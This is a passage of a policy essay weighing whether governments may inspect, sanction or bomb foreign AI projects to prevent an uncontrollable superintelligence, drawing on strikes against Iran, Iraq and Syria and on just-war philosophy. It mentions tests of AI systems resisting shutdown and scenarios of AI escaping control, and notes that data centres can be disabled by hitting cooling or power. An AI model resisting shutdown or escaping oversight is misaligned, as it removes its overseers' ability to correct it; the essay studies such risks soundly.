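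The six-month figure is the extra time Iran would need if it went all out for a bomb, so it may understate what the strikes achieved. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, wrote in March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment programme, according to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026). The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, told senators that Iran still had exactly as much uranium enriched to 60% as before, which he presented as evidence that it had been unwilling or unable to make more, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). On that view, the strikes had already stopped high-level enrichment for nine months.

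But Gabbard told the same Senate committee in person that Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency's first assessment of the 2025 strikes had also been less favourable than the CIA's. These officials disagreed about the effects of bombing large buildings at known locations. Judging how far a strike had set back an AI project would be harder.

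The main weakness in the case for the strikes is that they may not have eliminated Iran's uranium. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might still have enough for up to ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Nobody outside Iran can check, because the IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. Murphy reports that the agency's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

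When the attackers bombed Iran, they gave up an inspection of a new enrichment plant. Iran told the IAEA about the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

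The war of June 2025 killed about a thousand people in Iran and around 30 in Israel. The war that began in February 2026 has killed far more, with estimates ranging from about 9,000 to more than 15,000, and it was still going on in early December. The first attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at American allies across the region and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis. In May, a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant had to rely on diesel generators, according to the IAEA (2026).

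Force does not seem to have made Iran more willing to compromise. In July, American analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). By September, they believed Iran understood its own strengths better and was considering a major escalation, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026).

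The decision to bomb three enrichment plants does not deserve all the blame for this. The American government gave several reasons for the second war, including regime change. But one of them was to prevent an Iranian bomb, only eight months after strikes that President Trump said had "obliterated" the programme. A strike that delays a programme by a few months may have to be repeated, and each repetition adds to the risk of war. If each strike had an independent 10% chance of starting a major war, five strikes would have a 41% chance of starting at least one.

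### How far this carries over to data centres

An AI data centre is much easier to damage than an enrichment plant inside a mountain. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon sites in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. An attacker can shut down a large cluster without reaching the chips by destroying the cooling, transformers or generators. Owners can build underground or add air defences, but both are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

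The drone strikes are good evidence that a state can knock out a data centre. But Iran was attacking cloud services during a war, not trying to halt a training run, so we can't infer from the strikes how long such an attack would delay the development of a dangerous model.

A trained model, like the uranium that Iran had already enriched, can survive the destruction of the facility that produced it. Unlike uranium, which has to be physically stored somewhere, a model is a file that its owner can copy. Developers also routinely save copies during training, so a strike before training is finished might destroy only the most recent work. Like Jafar and his colleagues, the engineers would still know how to repeat the work.

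Chips would be the hardest part of a project to replace. If TSMC, the main maker of advanced chips, and its suppliers refused to sell to the owner of a bombed data centre, the delay could be much longer than it takes to put up a new building. France's refusal to help Iraq after 1981 had a similar effect. Refusing to sell chips would work best against a country with no chip industry of its own and least well against China, which has one, or the United States, whose government could put heavy pressure on the suppliers.

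The leading countries also have many large data centres, so they resemble Iran, with its scattered plants, more than Syria, with its single reactor. Destroying one data centre might stop a training run for a while, but the company could move the work to another. Attacking all of them would clearly be a war.

Inspections carry over to AI rather better, though with two differences. The first is that a training run leaves nothing like the uranium particles that IAEA inspectors found at al-Kibar after Syria had cleared the site. Inspectors could count chips, as they count centrifuges, but if they arrived late they would depend on records and on people willing to talk. The second is that Iraq, defeated and under severe sanctions, had little choice about the inspections that exposed its programme. Neither the United States nor China would accept such terms, and even MIRI's agreement would let each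 veto inspections. Iran after 2015 is a more realistic guide, since IAEA inspectors worked well there for as long as the governments wanted them to.

The nuclear record offers the least evidence on how a nuclear-armed state would respond to an attack on its nuclear sites. Fuhrmann found that several governments had considered such attacks, including the Soviet Union, which thought about striking China's sites in 1969. But the only actual attack he lists is Iraq's in 1991, when it fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed.

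Recent conventional attacks on nuclear-armed countries provide some indirect evidence. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2025. India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases in May 2025, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers a few weeks later. None of these attacks led to the use of nuclear weapons, so a conventional strike on a nuclear-armed country does not automatically end in catastrophe. But none of the attackers was trying to take away something the target believed would decide who dominated the world, which is how supporters of MAIM expect governments to see superintelligence.

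### Which ranges are plausible and which are guesses

Past strikes mostly delayed the programs they targeted. Suppose that each year of delay would let researchers remove a fifth of the risk. A strike that delayed superintelligence by six months, about as long as the 2025 strikes delayed Iran's path to a bomb, would then let them remove about a tenth. If rivals kept racing, the delay would last only until the next project caught up. The risk would not fall at all if nobody used the delay to reduce it.

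How much risk sanctions remove depends on how likely the target is to give in. If that chance is 5% to 30% and the target's projects account for half of the total risk, sanctions would remove 2.5% to 15% of the total.

| Measure | Plausible risk reduction | Chance of starting a war |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | From almost none to most of the risk in the inspected country, depending on access | Very low with the country's consent; higher if others punish a refusal by force |
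| Sanctions | 2.5% to 15%, if the target accounts for half of the risk | Low, except perhaps for an embargo on something vital |
| Strike on one leading project | Zero to 10%, or negative if it drives the work into hiding | One case in three against states without nuclear weapons; unknown against nuclear-armed states |

The one-in-three chance that a strike leads to war comes from the peacetime strikes on Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, of which only the last led to war. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 91%. For risk reduction, the evidence supports the upper limit better than the lower one. It is hard to find a strike that stopped a large, dispersed programme for years, so the 20% figure in the more favourable of the two earlier examples looks too high for any project with close rivals.

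If a strike removed 10% of the risk but carried a 2% chance of a war that killed a billion people, the threshold would be a 2.5% probability of catastrophe. If the chance of such a war were 20%, the threshold would be 25%. Most published estimates of the probability of catastrophe fall between those thresholds or close to them, and no past case shows which chance of war is more accurate for a strike on the United States or China.

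## How uncertainty about the estimate affects the case for coercion

Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe run from almost zero to almost certain. If a government wants to maximise expected value and has to decide once and for all, only its average estimate affects whether it should use force, so being this unsure is not in itself a reason to hold back.

Suppose a government thinks the sceptics, who put *p* at about 0.1%, are as likely to be right as the worried experts, who put it at 20%. Its average estimate is 10.05%, and it should make the same decision as it would if it knew that *p* was 10.05%.

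A measure's expected benefit rises in direct proportion to *p*, the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a strike would remove a tenth of the risk but has a 2% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people. It would save more lives than it takes, in expectation, only if *p* is above 2.5%. If *p* is 0.1%, the strike would be expected to save 800,000 lives and kill 20 million people, a net loss of 19.2 million lives. If *p* is 20%, it would be expected to save 160 million, a net gain of 140 million. If these two values of *p* are equally likely, the expected net gain is 60.4 million lives, the same as if *p* were known to be 10.05%, their average.

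So expert disagreement alone does not defeat the expected-value case for this strike. High estimates also raise the average a lot. A government that was 87% sure the sceptics were right would still have an average estimate of 2.7%, slightly above the threshold.

The calculation may be wrong to assume that the strike would remove the same share of the risk whichever estimate is right. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody knows how productive safety research is. A short delay makes AI much safer if the research is very productive, but the same improvement could take years if it is weak. The worried experts might be right because safety research is hard, in which case a short delay would achieve little. Suppose the strike would remove a tenth of the risk if *p* is 0.1%, but only a fiftieth if *p* is 20%. It would save 16.4 million lives on average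 and cause 20 million deaths, so the government should not strike, even though its average estimate is still 10.05%.

Governments can also often delay a decision, and many people doubt that a good expected value alone justifies an act of war.

### When it pays to wait

A government cannot undo a strike, but if it holds off, it may still be able to strike later. Suppose it will learn within a year which group is right. If it waits, it will strike only if *p* turns out to be 20%. It then has an even chance of gaining 140 million lives or nothing, an average of 70 million. That is 9.6 million more than it would gain by striking now. The extra lives come entirely from not striking if the sceptics are right.

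The government has to set this gain against the risk it runs during the year. The catastrophe might happen before the year is over. The target might also copy its model or move its chips underground, so that a later strike would prevent less. In this example, waiting is better only if it costs the strike less than 12% of its benefit. The balance changes with the chance of war:

| Chance of war | Threshold | Average gain from striking now | Average gain from waiting | Share of the strike's benefit that waiting can lose and still be the best choice |
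|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 60.4 million lives | 70 million | 12% |
| 6% | 7.5% | 20.4 million | 50 million | 37% |
| 10% | 12.5% | A loss of 19.6 million | 30 million | 37.5% |
| 20% | 25% | A loss of 119.6 million | Zero | None, since the government would never strike |

If a strike had a 10% chance of starting a war, striking now would do more harm than good, but it would still be worth keeping the option in case the worried experts turn out to be right. If the chance of war were 20%, even the worried experts' estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be too low to justify a strike, so finding out who is right could not change the decision.

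Real evidence would settle much less than this. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, sceptics and worried experts looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might bring the two groups closer together. One of the best questions was about tests of whether AI systems can act autonomously and resist being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. They made these forecasts in the spring of 2023, and evidence may be arriving faster now. But much of their disagreement was about longer-term questions, such as whether an advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone, and waiting a year might not settle those.

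Evidence is also worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a participant who puts the risk at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and the other answer would raise it to 29.7%. If a strike is justified once the risk exceeds 2.5%, the participant would go ahead either way and has no reason to wait. If the threshold is 12.5%, the reassuring answer would rule the strike out. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, an alarming answer would raise the estimate to 3.37%, so the evidence would be useful even with the 2.5% threshold.

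Inspection lets a government look for evidence instead of waiting for it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses a similar choice for companies adopting AI. A company can deploy a system at once, at a cost it will not recover. It can wait, which costs nothing but teaches it little about how the system would work in its own business. Or it can run a cheap pilot and commit later if the results are good.

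An inspection is like the pilot. If it has a 0.01% chance of starting the same war, the expected loss is 100,000 lives. In the example with a 2% chance of war, learning for certain which group is right is worth 9.6 million lives, so an inspection would be worthwhile if it provided just over 1% of that value. A government can also stop inspecting if it learns nothing.

A company's pilot project is useful only if the results might change what the company does, and the same is true of government inspections. If a government would keep its restrictions after a reassuring report and do nothing more after an alarming one, the inspections have no value for its decisions. The government should therefore decide in advance which findings would lead it to relax or tighten its restrictions.

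### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Giving the two groups even chances was arbitrary. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. Its example is a six-sided die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, but we have no basis for choosing a figure within that range. CSET recommends giving decision-makers both a lower and an upper figure, which it calls Belief and Plausibility.

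Suppose the evidence supports only a range for *p*, from 0.1% to 20%. The inspection's threshold of 0.025% is below the whole range, so the case for inspecting holds on every defensible estimate. The case for a strike with a 25% threshold fails throughout the range. But a strike with a 2.5% threshold falls inside the range, and reasonable decision rules give different answers about whether to carry it out.

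One rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. If the government does nothing, the worst case is a *p* of 20%, with 1.6 billion expected deaths. If it strikes, the worst case is 1.46 billion expected deaths, including those from war. Under this rule, the government should strike, as though the highest defensible estimate were correct.

This rule may appeal to people who favour precaution about technology, but it also requires precaution about war. If the chance that the strike starts a war could be from 2% to 20%, the worst case after a strike rises to 1.64 billion deaths, and under the rule the government should do nothing.

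Gan applies a worst-case standard to a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival does not catch up. The regulator can guarantee both promises only if it can keep them at every level of research productivity it cannot rule out. In an illustrative scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Halving the danger takes 2.9 months with every chip devoted to safety research, so bringing it under the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. Developers have 30 months in all. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. A regulator that could not rule this out would have to give up one of them.

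Another rule is to depart from the status quo only if every defensible estimate supports the change. Under this rule, the government would inspect but not strike, because the strike would do net harm if *p* is 0.1%. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. But what the rule permits depends on what counts as the status quo. A company that builds superintelligence also departs from the status quo, and it would struggle to show that building is worthwhile on every defensible estimate, including a 20% chance of catastrophe.

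Under both rules, the most extreme estimates in the range determine whether coercion is justified. If the range includes Yampolskiy's 99%, the worst-case rule supports much more dangerous strikes, and if it includes LeCun's zero, the status quo rule forbids even inspections. With a range, governments don't have to invent an average, but they still have to judge whose estimates to take seriously.

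### Dipert's standard of proof

A court requires proof of guilt before it imprisons someone, even when imprisonment would probably do more good than harm. *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (Dipert, 2006) proposes a demanding standard of proof for preventive war. Dipert thinks preventive war is sometimes morally permissible, but that earlier writers asked mostly whether a threat was real and neglected how well a government could know that it was.

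Dipert imagines a neighbour who has attacked your family before and has sworn to do it again. You learn that he has just received a mortar. You have no defence against it, no police will help, and you cannot disable it without probably killing him. You don't know whether he will use it tomorrow or next month. Dipert thinks you may attack first, but only if you have very strong evidence for all of this.

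Dipert argues that the justification for war rises with the probability of the attack, the harm it would do and the danger of waiting. He roughly multiplies these together, so a greater harm can partly make up for a lower probability, but each must also exceed a minimum. He says that evidence that makes a threat only "somewhat likely" never justifies preventive war. People who maximise expected value set no such minimum, so once they count a vast future, a one-in-100-million chance of catastrophe could be enough to justify a strike.

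He sets several requirements for the evidence:

- It must make both the enemy's hostility and its dangerous weapons "all but certain". Feeling certain is not enough.
- The government must have made a reasonable effort to find evidence against its view and found nothing substantial.
- The government must have good reason to trust its own judgement, because the sources it relies on have usually been right before.
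- It should be able to persuade other states. If many like-minded governments remain unconvinced, especially ones with intelligence services of their own, that is strong evidence that it has not met the standard.

Dipert thinks other states matter because they can notice mistakes, but he does not think a government needs the UN Security Council's permission. He sets a higher standard when the threat is more distant, since there is more time to gather information and correct errors, and a slightly lower one if the attack could destroy the whole country rather than one city.

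Dipert put a rough number on the standard by running computer simulations in which two players repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. Some players only retaliated, while others also attacked when they expected an attack within a move or two. The anticipatory players often did better, and with some settings the two sides together suffered less destruction. But total destruction increased if much more than 10% of the anticipatory attacks were mistakes. Dipert therefore suggests that a government needs to be right roughly 90% of the time. He notes that this figure was highly sensitive to the payoffs he chose, and the game is a very simple model of war, so 90% is at best a rough guide.

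A strike on an AI project would fail this test on almost any published estimate. A 20% chance of catastrophe falls far short of near certainty. Yampolskiy's 99% is high enough, but Dipert requires evidence that would justify such confidence, and informed people who have examined the same evidence reach very different conclusions. The sceptics remained unpersuaded after weeks of debate with the worried experts. Nobody has a record of correctly judging which superintelligences would escape control, because none has been built.

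Supporters of a strike could reply that inspectors or spies might prove beyond reasonable doubt that a state is conducting a forbidden training run, and so imposing a serious risk on everyone. But Dipert's standard requires near-certainty about the attack itself. His neighbour has threatened to kill the family, whereas most AI developers are trying to avoid a catastrophe. To meet his standard, a government would need to be nearly certain that the developers will fail to avoid one.

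The stronger objection is that the standard may be too strict for a danger this large. At a 20% probability of extinction, the expected death toll is 1.6 billion people, and a rule that forbids action until the danger is nearly certain might prevent it until too late. Dipert was writing about attacks on single nations, and someone could accept his reasoning but lower the standard further for a threat to all of humanity. Dipert would still insist on a minimum, because governments that go to war over possible threats will often be wrong, and their rivals can use the same excuse.

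War can require strong evidence even if inspection requires much less. Police similarly need less evidence to search a house than a court needs to convict its owner, partly because a search can find the evidence needed for a conviction.

Vergara (2023), in *Rethinking Preemption And Prevention*, argues that pre-emptive war differs from preventive war in how certain the wrong is, not how soon it will happen. By that definition, bombing an AI project that might cause a catastrophe next week would still be preventive if the catastrophe was far from certain.

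### The most alarmed state decides

If any government may strike alone, there will be too many strikes, even if every government judges carefully. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose a strike on a certain project would be a mistake, and nine states could carry it out. Each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to strike. The chance that all nine hold back is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so there is about a 37% chance that at least one strikes.

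A mistaken strike can happen even if no state is selfish or reckless. Some states will overestimate the value of a strike and others will underestimate it, but the state with the highest estimate can strike regardless of the others' caution. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth. To bring the combined chance of a mistaken strike down to 5%, each of the nine states would have to be wrong only about 0.6% of the time.

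Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such situations should be less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence before deciding. If they cannot, each can ask what they should believe if they are the only one in favour, since that is when their decision matters. Or they can defer to the group, such as by voting. If the nine states struck only when at least five agreed, the chance of a mistaken strike would fall from 37% to about 1 in 30,000.

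That figure depends on the states' errors being independent, and states that share intelligence often make the same mistake. If their errors were always identical, the chance of a mistaken strike would be 5% whether they voted or acted alone. The real chance is probably in between. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that agents who know they are fallible will hold back voluntarily. This is true of ideally rational agents, but a government that believes its country's survival is at stake may be less willing to doubt its own judgment. It may also have selfish reasons to strike, which the model leaves out.

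An equal and opposite problem arises when any member of a group can block a good decision, as with vetoes on the Security Council. MIRI's November 2025 agreement has both problems, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection, and each could take Protective Action without the other's approval. If each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly vetoing a useful inspection, at least one would block it about 10% of the time. The curse is a strong reason to reverse these rules, so that a few members can trigger an inspection but many must agree before anyone uses force.

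It also gives a reason to restrain AI developers. If nine companies could build superintelligence and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that its system was safe, the chance that at least one went ahead would again be 37%. A binding rule could prevent the most optimistic company from deciding for everyone, just as a vote among states could prevent the most alarmed state from doing so.

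Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people who acted alone have often done good. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought they should stay secret, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them and revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. But a leak is much milder than an air strike, and people may remember successful dissenters better than those who were wrong.

### What the United States believed about Iraq

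The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a preventive war, and investigators could later compare its main justification with what they found in the country. American intelligence agencies set out their conclusions in a National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces the confidence they attached to each conclusion. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion, and the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry, reports its findings.

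| Judgement in October 2002 | Confidence | Findings after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | High | No biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones |
| Iraq is likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No evidence of any attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991 |
| When Saddam Hussein would use such weapons | Low | He had no significant stockpile to use |

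Before the 2003 war, US intelligence agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed, but wrong about nearly everything else they claimed about its weapons. They were also least confident about whether and when Iraq would attack, the question that mattered most to the case for war. A government considering a strike on an AI project might similarly be confident about the number of chips in a building but have little idea what the finished system would do.

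The WMD Commission thought it reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors. But the suspicion hardened into a presumption, and analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. When Iraq bought aluminium tubes, most agencies concluded that they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story. One source, code-named Curveball, made up nearly all their information about mobile biological weapons plants.

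The same reasoning would be dangerous in the search for secret AI projects. If analysts expect a state to hide its data centres well, they may treat finding none as a sign of good concealment, and then no evidence could clear the accused state.

Before the Gulf War, the agencies had made the opposite mistake and underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990, before inspectors uncovered the secret programme, they thought Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. Embarrassment over that error made analysts more willing to believe the worst in 2002, when they overestimated the threat. The two errors give the agencies a poor record by Dipert's standard.

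Dipert thinks it was highly rational to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, even though it did not. But he doubts that chemical weapons were a serious enough threat to justify war, and thinks the evidence for biological and nuclear weapons almost certainly fell short of his standard. He also thinks the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland probably met his requirement about persuading other states. This makes the requirement look too weak, because other major intelligence services had made the same mistake as the American ones, and allies who agree because they share sources and assumptions provide little independent confirmation.

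UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were gathering better evidence. Kerr's *Contrasting Views on Iraq's WMD* compares the October estimate with their reports from March 2003. On 7 March, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. On the estimate's assumption that Iraq was years from a bomb, waiting a few more months would have carried little risk and might have prevented the war.

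Some American leaders had openly set aside the need for good evidence. In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, reading from his book in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that if there was even a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, the government should respond as though it were "a certainty". In a Democracy Now! interview, also titled *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind argued that this thinking later shaped the Iraq war.

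Cheney's doctrine departs from expected-value reasoning by treating a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty, which exaggerates the benefit of acting by a factor of 100. At a 1% probability, the strike with a 2% chance of war would, in expectation, save 8 million lives and cause 20 million deaths. A government that treated the catastrophe as certain would believe it was saving 800 million lives. To be consistent, it would also have to treat the 2% chance of war as a certainty and expect a billion deaths, so it should not strike. Nobody could govern this way, and Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration plainly did not treat every 1% threat as certain.

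Analysts were highly confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, so their estimate was well above the 1% in Cheney's doctrine. A government that rejected the doctrine but trusted its analysts could still have made the same mistake.

### When delay cannot be undone

The case for waiting assumes that a government can still act once it knows more. McMahan notes that it could once seem reasonable to let an enemy strike first, because a country could often still defend itself afterwards. A superintelligence that had escaped control might leave nobody able to defend themselves. If an AI project is about to lose control of one, waiting is as irreversible as bombing the project.

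Climate economists face a similar choice between acting now and waiting to learn how sensitive the climate is. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best if researchers learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that acting early is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point may come soon. AI may resemble the second case. The sceptics and worried experts expected the best available evidence to resolve only a twentieth of their disagreement by 2030, and AI systems have improved greatly in a single year.

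In the example with a 2% chance of war, suppose the target would copy its model to other sites during a year's wait, halving the benefit of a later strike. The average gain from waiting would fall from 70 million lives to 30 million, compared with 60.4 million from striking now, so a government that waited out of caution would be making the more dangerous choice.

This is a strong argument for slowing development while evidence comes in. Slowing down keeps open the option of stopping later and does not necessarily require a strike. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up is risky because the company cannot reverse it, but waiting delays the benefits. They prove that, in their model, the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the company may scale up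 in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more.

Gan separates the danger of building a more capable model from the danger of running existing ones. A complete pause removes the danger of building while it lasts, but the existing models still pose a risk every month. A pause therefore reduces total risk only if what researchers learn during it removes more danger later than the existing models pose in the meantime.

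A government can limit how fast its own companies develop AI without risking war, but it can't do the same to a foreign project that ignores sanctions and refuses inspectors. The argument from irreversibility supports force most strongly against such a project. A nuclear war would also be irreversible, though, and if a strike only delayed the project, the government would soon face the same choice again. It might then know less than it did the first time, because the bombed state would probably be even less willing to let inspectors in.

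## Whether preventive force can be just or lawful

A government could correctly calculate that bombing an AI project would save more lives than it would take, and still be wrong to bomb it. The people in the building have a right to life, and they don't lose it just because killing them would save more people elsewhere. International law also doesn't let states use force whenever the expected benefits exceed the harms.

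### Walzer's objection

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer objected that preventive war kills people who are not yet threatening anyone. In the just war tradition, soldiers may attack enemy soldiers because those soldiers endanger others. But when a preventive war begins, the other side's soldiers may only be training or guarding their barracks. McMahan quotes Walzer's warning that the attacker will always face the charge of making war on soldiers "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". The objection seems even stronger when the targets are the staff of an AI company, who have not joined an army.

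Walzer accepts a first strike if the enemy clearly intends to do harm, is actively preparing to do it, and would become much more dangerous if the threatened state waited. An AI project could meet the last two conditions, but most developers don't intend to harm anyone.

*Risking aggression*, a paper on just war theory, argues that states have to live with some risk of attack for the sake of global peace. They may prepare for aggression and try to prevent it by other means, but they may not start a war, because a hostile state that has not yet attacked still has rights. This is reasonable when a country can survive the attack it failed to prevent, but much harder to accept when everyone could die. Even then, the argument has some merit, because every nuclear-armed state already exposes the rest of the world to some risk of catastrophe, and a rule that allowed force against anyone who did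 so would allow attacks on all of them.

### Overriding someone's rights

McMahan thinks Walzer's test is too narrow. In his view, people who are morally responsible for an unjust threat are legitimate targets, even if they are not attacking anyone yet. He tests this view with two imaginary cases.

In the Paralysis Case, you have an illness that will leave you temporarily paralysed in about a week. An old enemy tells you he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him discussing the plan and find the details in his diary. He persuades the police that you are delusional, and you can't go into hiding because only one hospital has the equipment to keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill him now, though his attack is not imminent. Imminence normally matters because an imminent attack is good evidence of harm and leaves no time to call the police. Here you already have good evidence,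 and the police have refused to help.

In the Future Killer Case, doctors find that a five-year-old boy has a rare combination of genes that gives him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. He has committed no crime. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to lock him away for life, but not to kill him if locking him away would protect people well enough.

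The boy may be at least as likely to kill as the enemy in the Paralysis Case, but only the enemy has done something to make himself morally liable to force, so killing him does not wrong him. Locking up the boy would wrong him, even if the need to protect others overrides his rights. Society would owe him compensation and would have to make his life as normal and happy as possible.

On McMahan's view, a high probability of catastrophe can never by itself make anyone a legitimate target. It can only help to justify wronging people who are not liable to attack, and only if the alternative would be disastrous. Extinction would certainly be disastrous, so his argument does not rule out a strike on innocent people, though the attacker could not claim that they had made themselves liable to it.

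### When a preventive attack may be just

McMahan describes three kinds of case in which the target of a preventive attack may be liable to attack. In one, the target has already committed a related wrong. McMahan imagines a violent husband who is holding his wife captive and will leave for military service in two days. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him, but his wife also reasonably fears that he will kill her before he leaves. McMahan thinks the two threats together can justify killing him in his sleep. A wrong unrelated to the danger she faces, such as cheating on his taxes, would not have made him liable.

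In another kind of case, the target, like the enemy with the diary, has begun to carry out a plot. The most controversial kind involves an enemy who has decided to kill you but has made no preparations. McMahan thinks even this decision can make him liable, because it has greatly increased your risk of being murdered.

McMahan compares Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor to the Paralysis Case and thinks there is a very strong case that it was legitimate. Iraq was officially still at war with Israel, and an official newspaper in Baghdad had described the reactor as a weapon against "the Zionist enemy". Israel believed it had to act immediately because bombing the reactor once it was running would have released radioactive material. McMahan also gives weight to his belief that the raid killed nobody, but 11 people died. The threat was also less serious than he supposed if the reactor was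 as poor a route to a bomb as Iraqi scientists later suggested.

Despite his verdict on Osirak, McMahan thinks preventive war is almost never justified in practice, because it is hard to predict what a state will do. A person's diary can be good evidence of what they will do, but a state's behaviour depends on many officials who disagree and may lose power. He suggests counting how many of the predictions about states in last year's newspapers came true.

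### A state that breaks the treaty

A member of MIRI's treaty that secretly trained a model far above the limit would be somewhat like the violent husband, because the same act would wrong the other members and increase the danger to them. A member that was late in updating its chip register would be more like the tax cheat, unless it was hiding the chips for a dangerous project.

Breaching the treaty would not by itself justify killing anyone. Most of the justification would have to come from the risk of catastrophe, so a small violation by a state far behind the leaders would not be enough. The treaty would still provide some justification, because the government would have accepted the rule and known the penalty, though the engineers might have had no say in either.

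A government that planned to use superintelligence to disarm its rivals would resemble the enemy with the diary. Supporters of MAIM fear this situation, but a rival would need evidence of the plan to justify an attack. David Rodin, an Oxford philosopher of war, told Gildea in *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?* that a state may not attack only because a shift in the balance of power would make a future attack on it more likely.

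Rodin also thinks treating a plan as grounds for attack leads to a paradox. If a hostile intention and active preparations are enough to justify a first strike, a state that announces a policy of preventive war and prepares to carry it out has given its enemies grounds to strike it. A coalition that threatened to bomb foreign data centres would be in this position. It could reply that the target can avoid the attack by stopping its project, whereas nobody can avoid an escaped superintelligence. This is a good reply if the project is that dangerous, but a government that doubts the danger would see only a coalition preparing to attack it.

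### Developers who mean no harm

The hardest case involves a company in a state that never joined the treaty. Suppose its engineers think the system they are training has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. They have broken no promise, and they hope nobody will die.

Rodin thinks defensive force requires a wrongful act that has already set the harm in motion. He imagines someone pulling a lever on a machine that will kill you in a year. You may stop that person now if you will have no later chance to save yourself, because the attack has already begun. But you may not kill a jealous man who is about to find a letter proving your affair with his wife, even if you are almost certain that he will then try to kill you, because he has not done anything wrong yet.

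Starting the training run seems closer to pulling the lever, except that the machine has only a one-in-ten chance of working. If a man aimed a ten-chamber revolver with one bullet at a stranger and was about to pull the trigger, the stranger would surely be justified in shooting him if nothing else would stop him. This would be true even if the man had bet on an empty chamber and meant to share his winnings with the stranger. So someone who knowingly imposes a grave risk on people without their consent can be liable to defensive force, even if he doesn't want to harm them.

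Tiny risks are different. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), McMahan imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. He thinks the driver is liable to defensive force because the driver chose to do something that carries a small risk of killing people. But the driver becomes liable only when the car actually threatens someone, so the small risk that each car poses would not justify destroying every car on the road.

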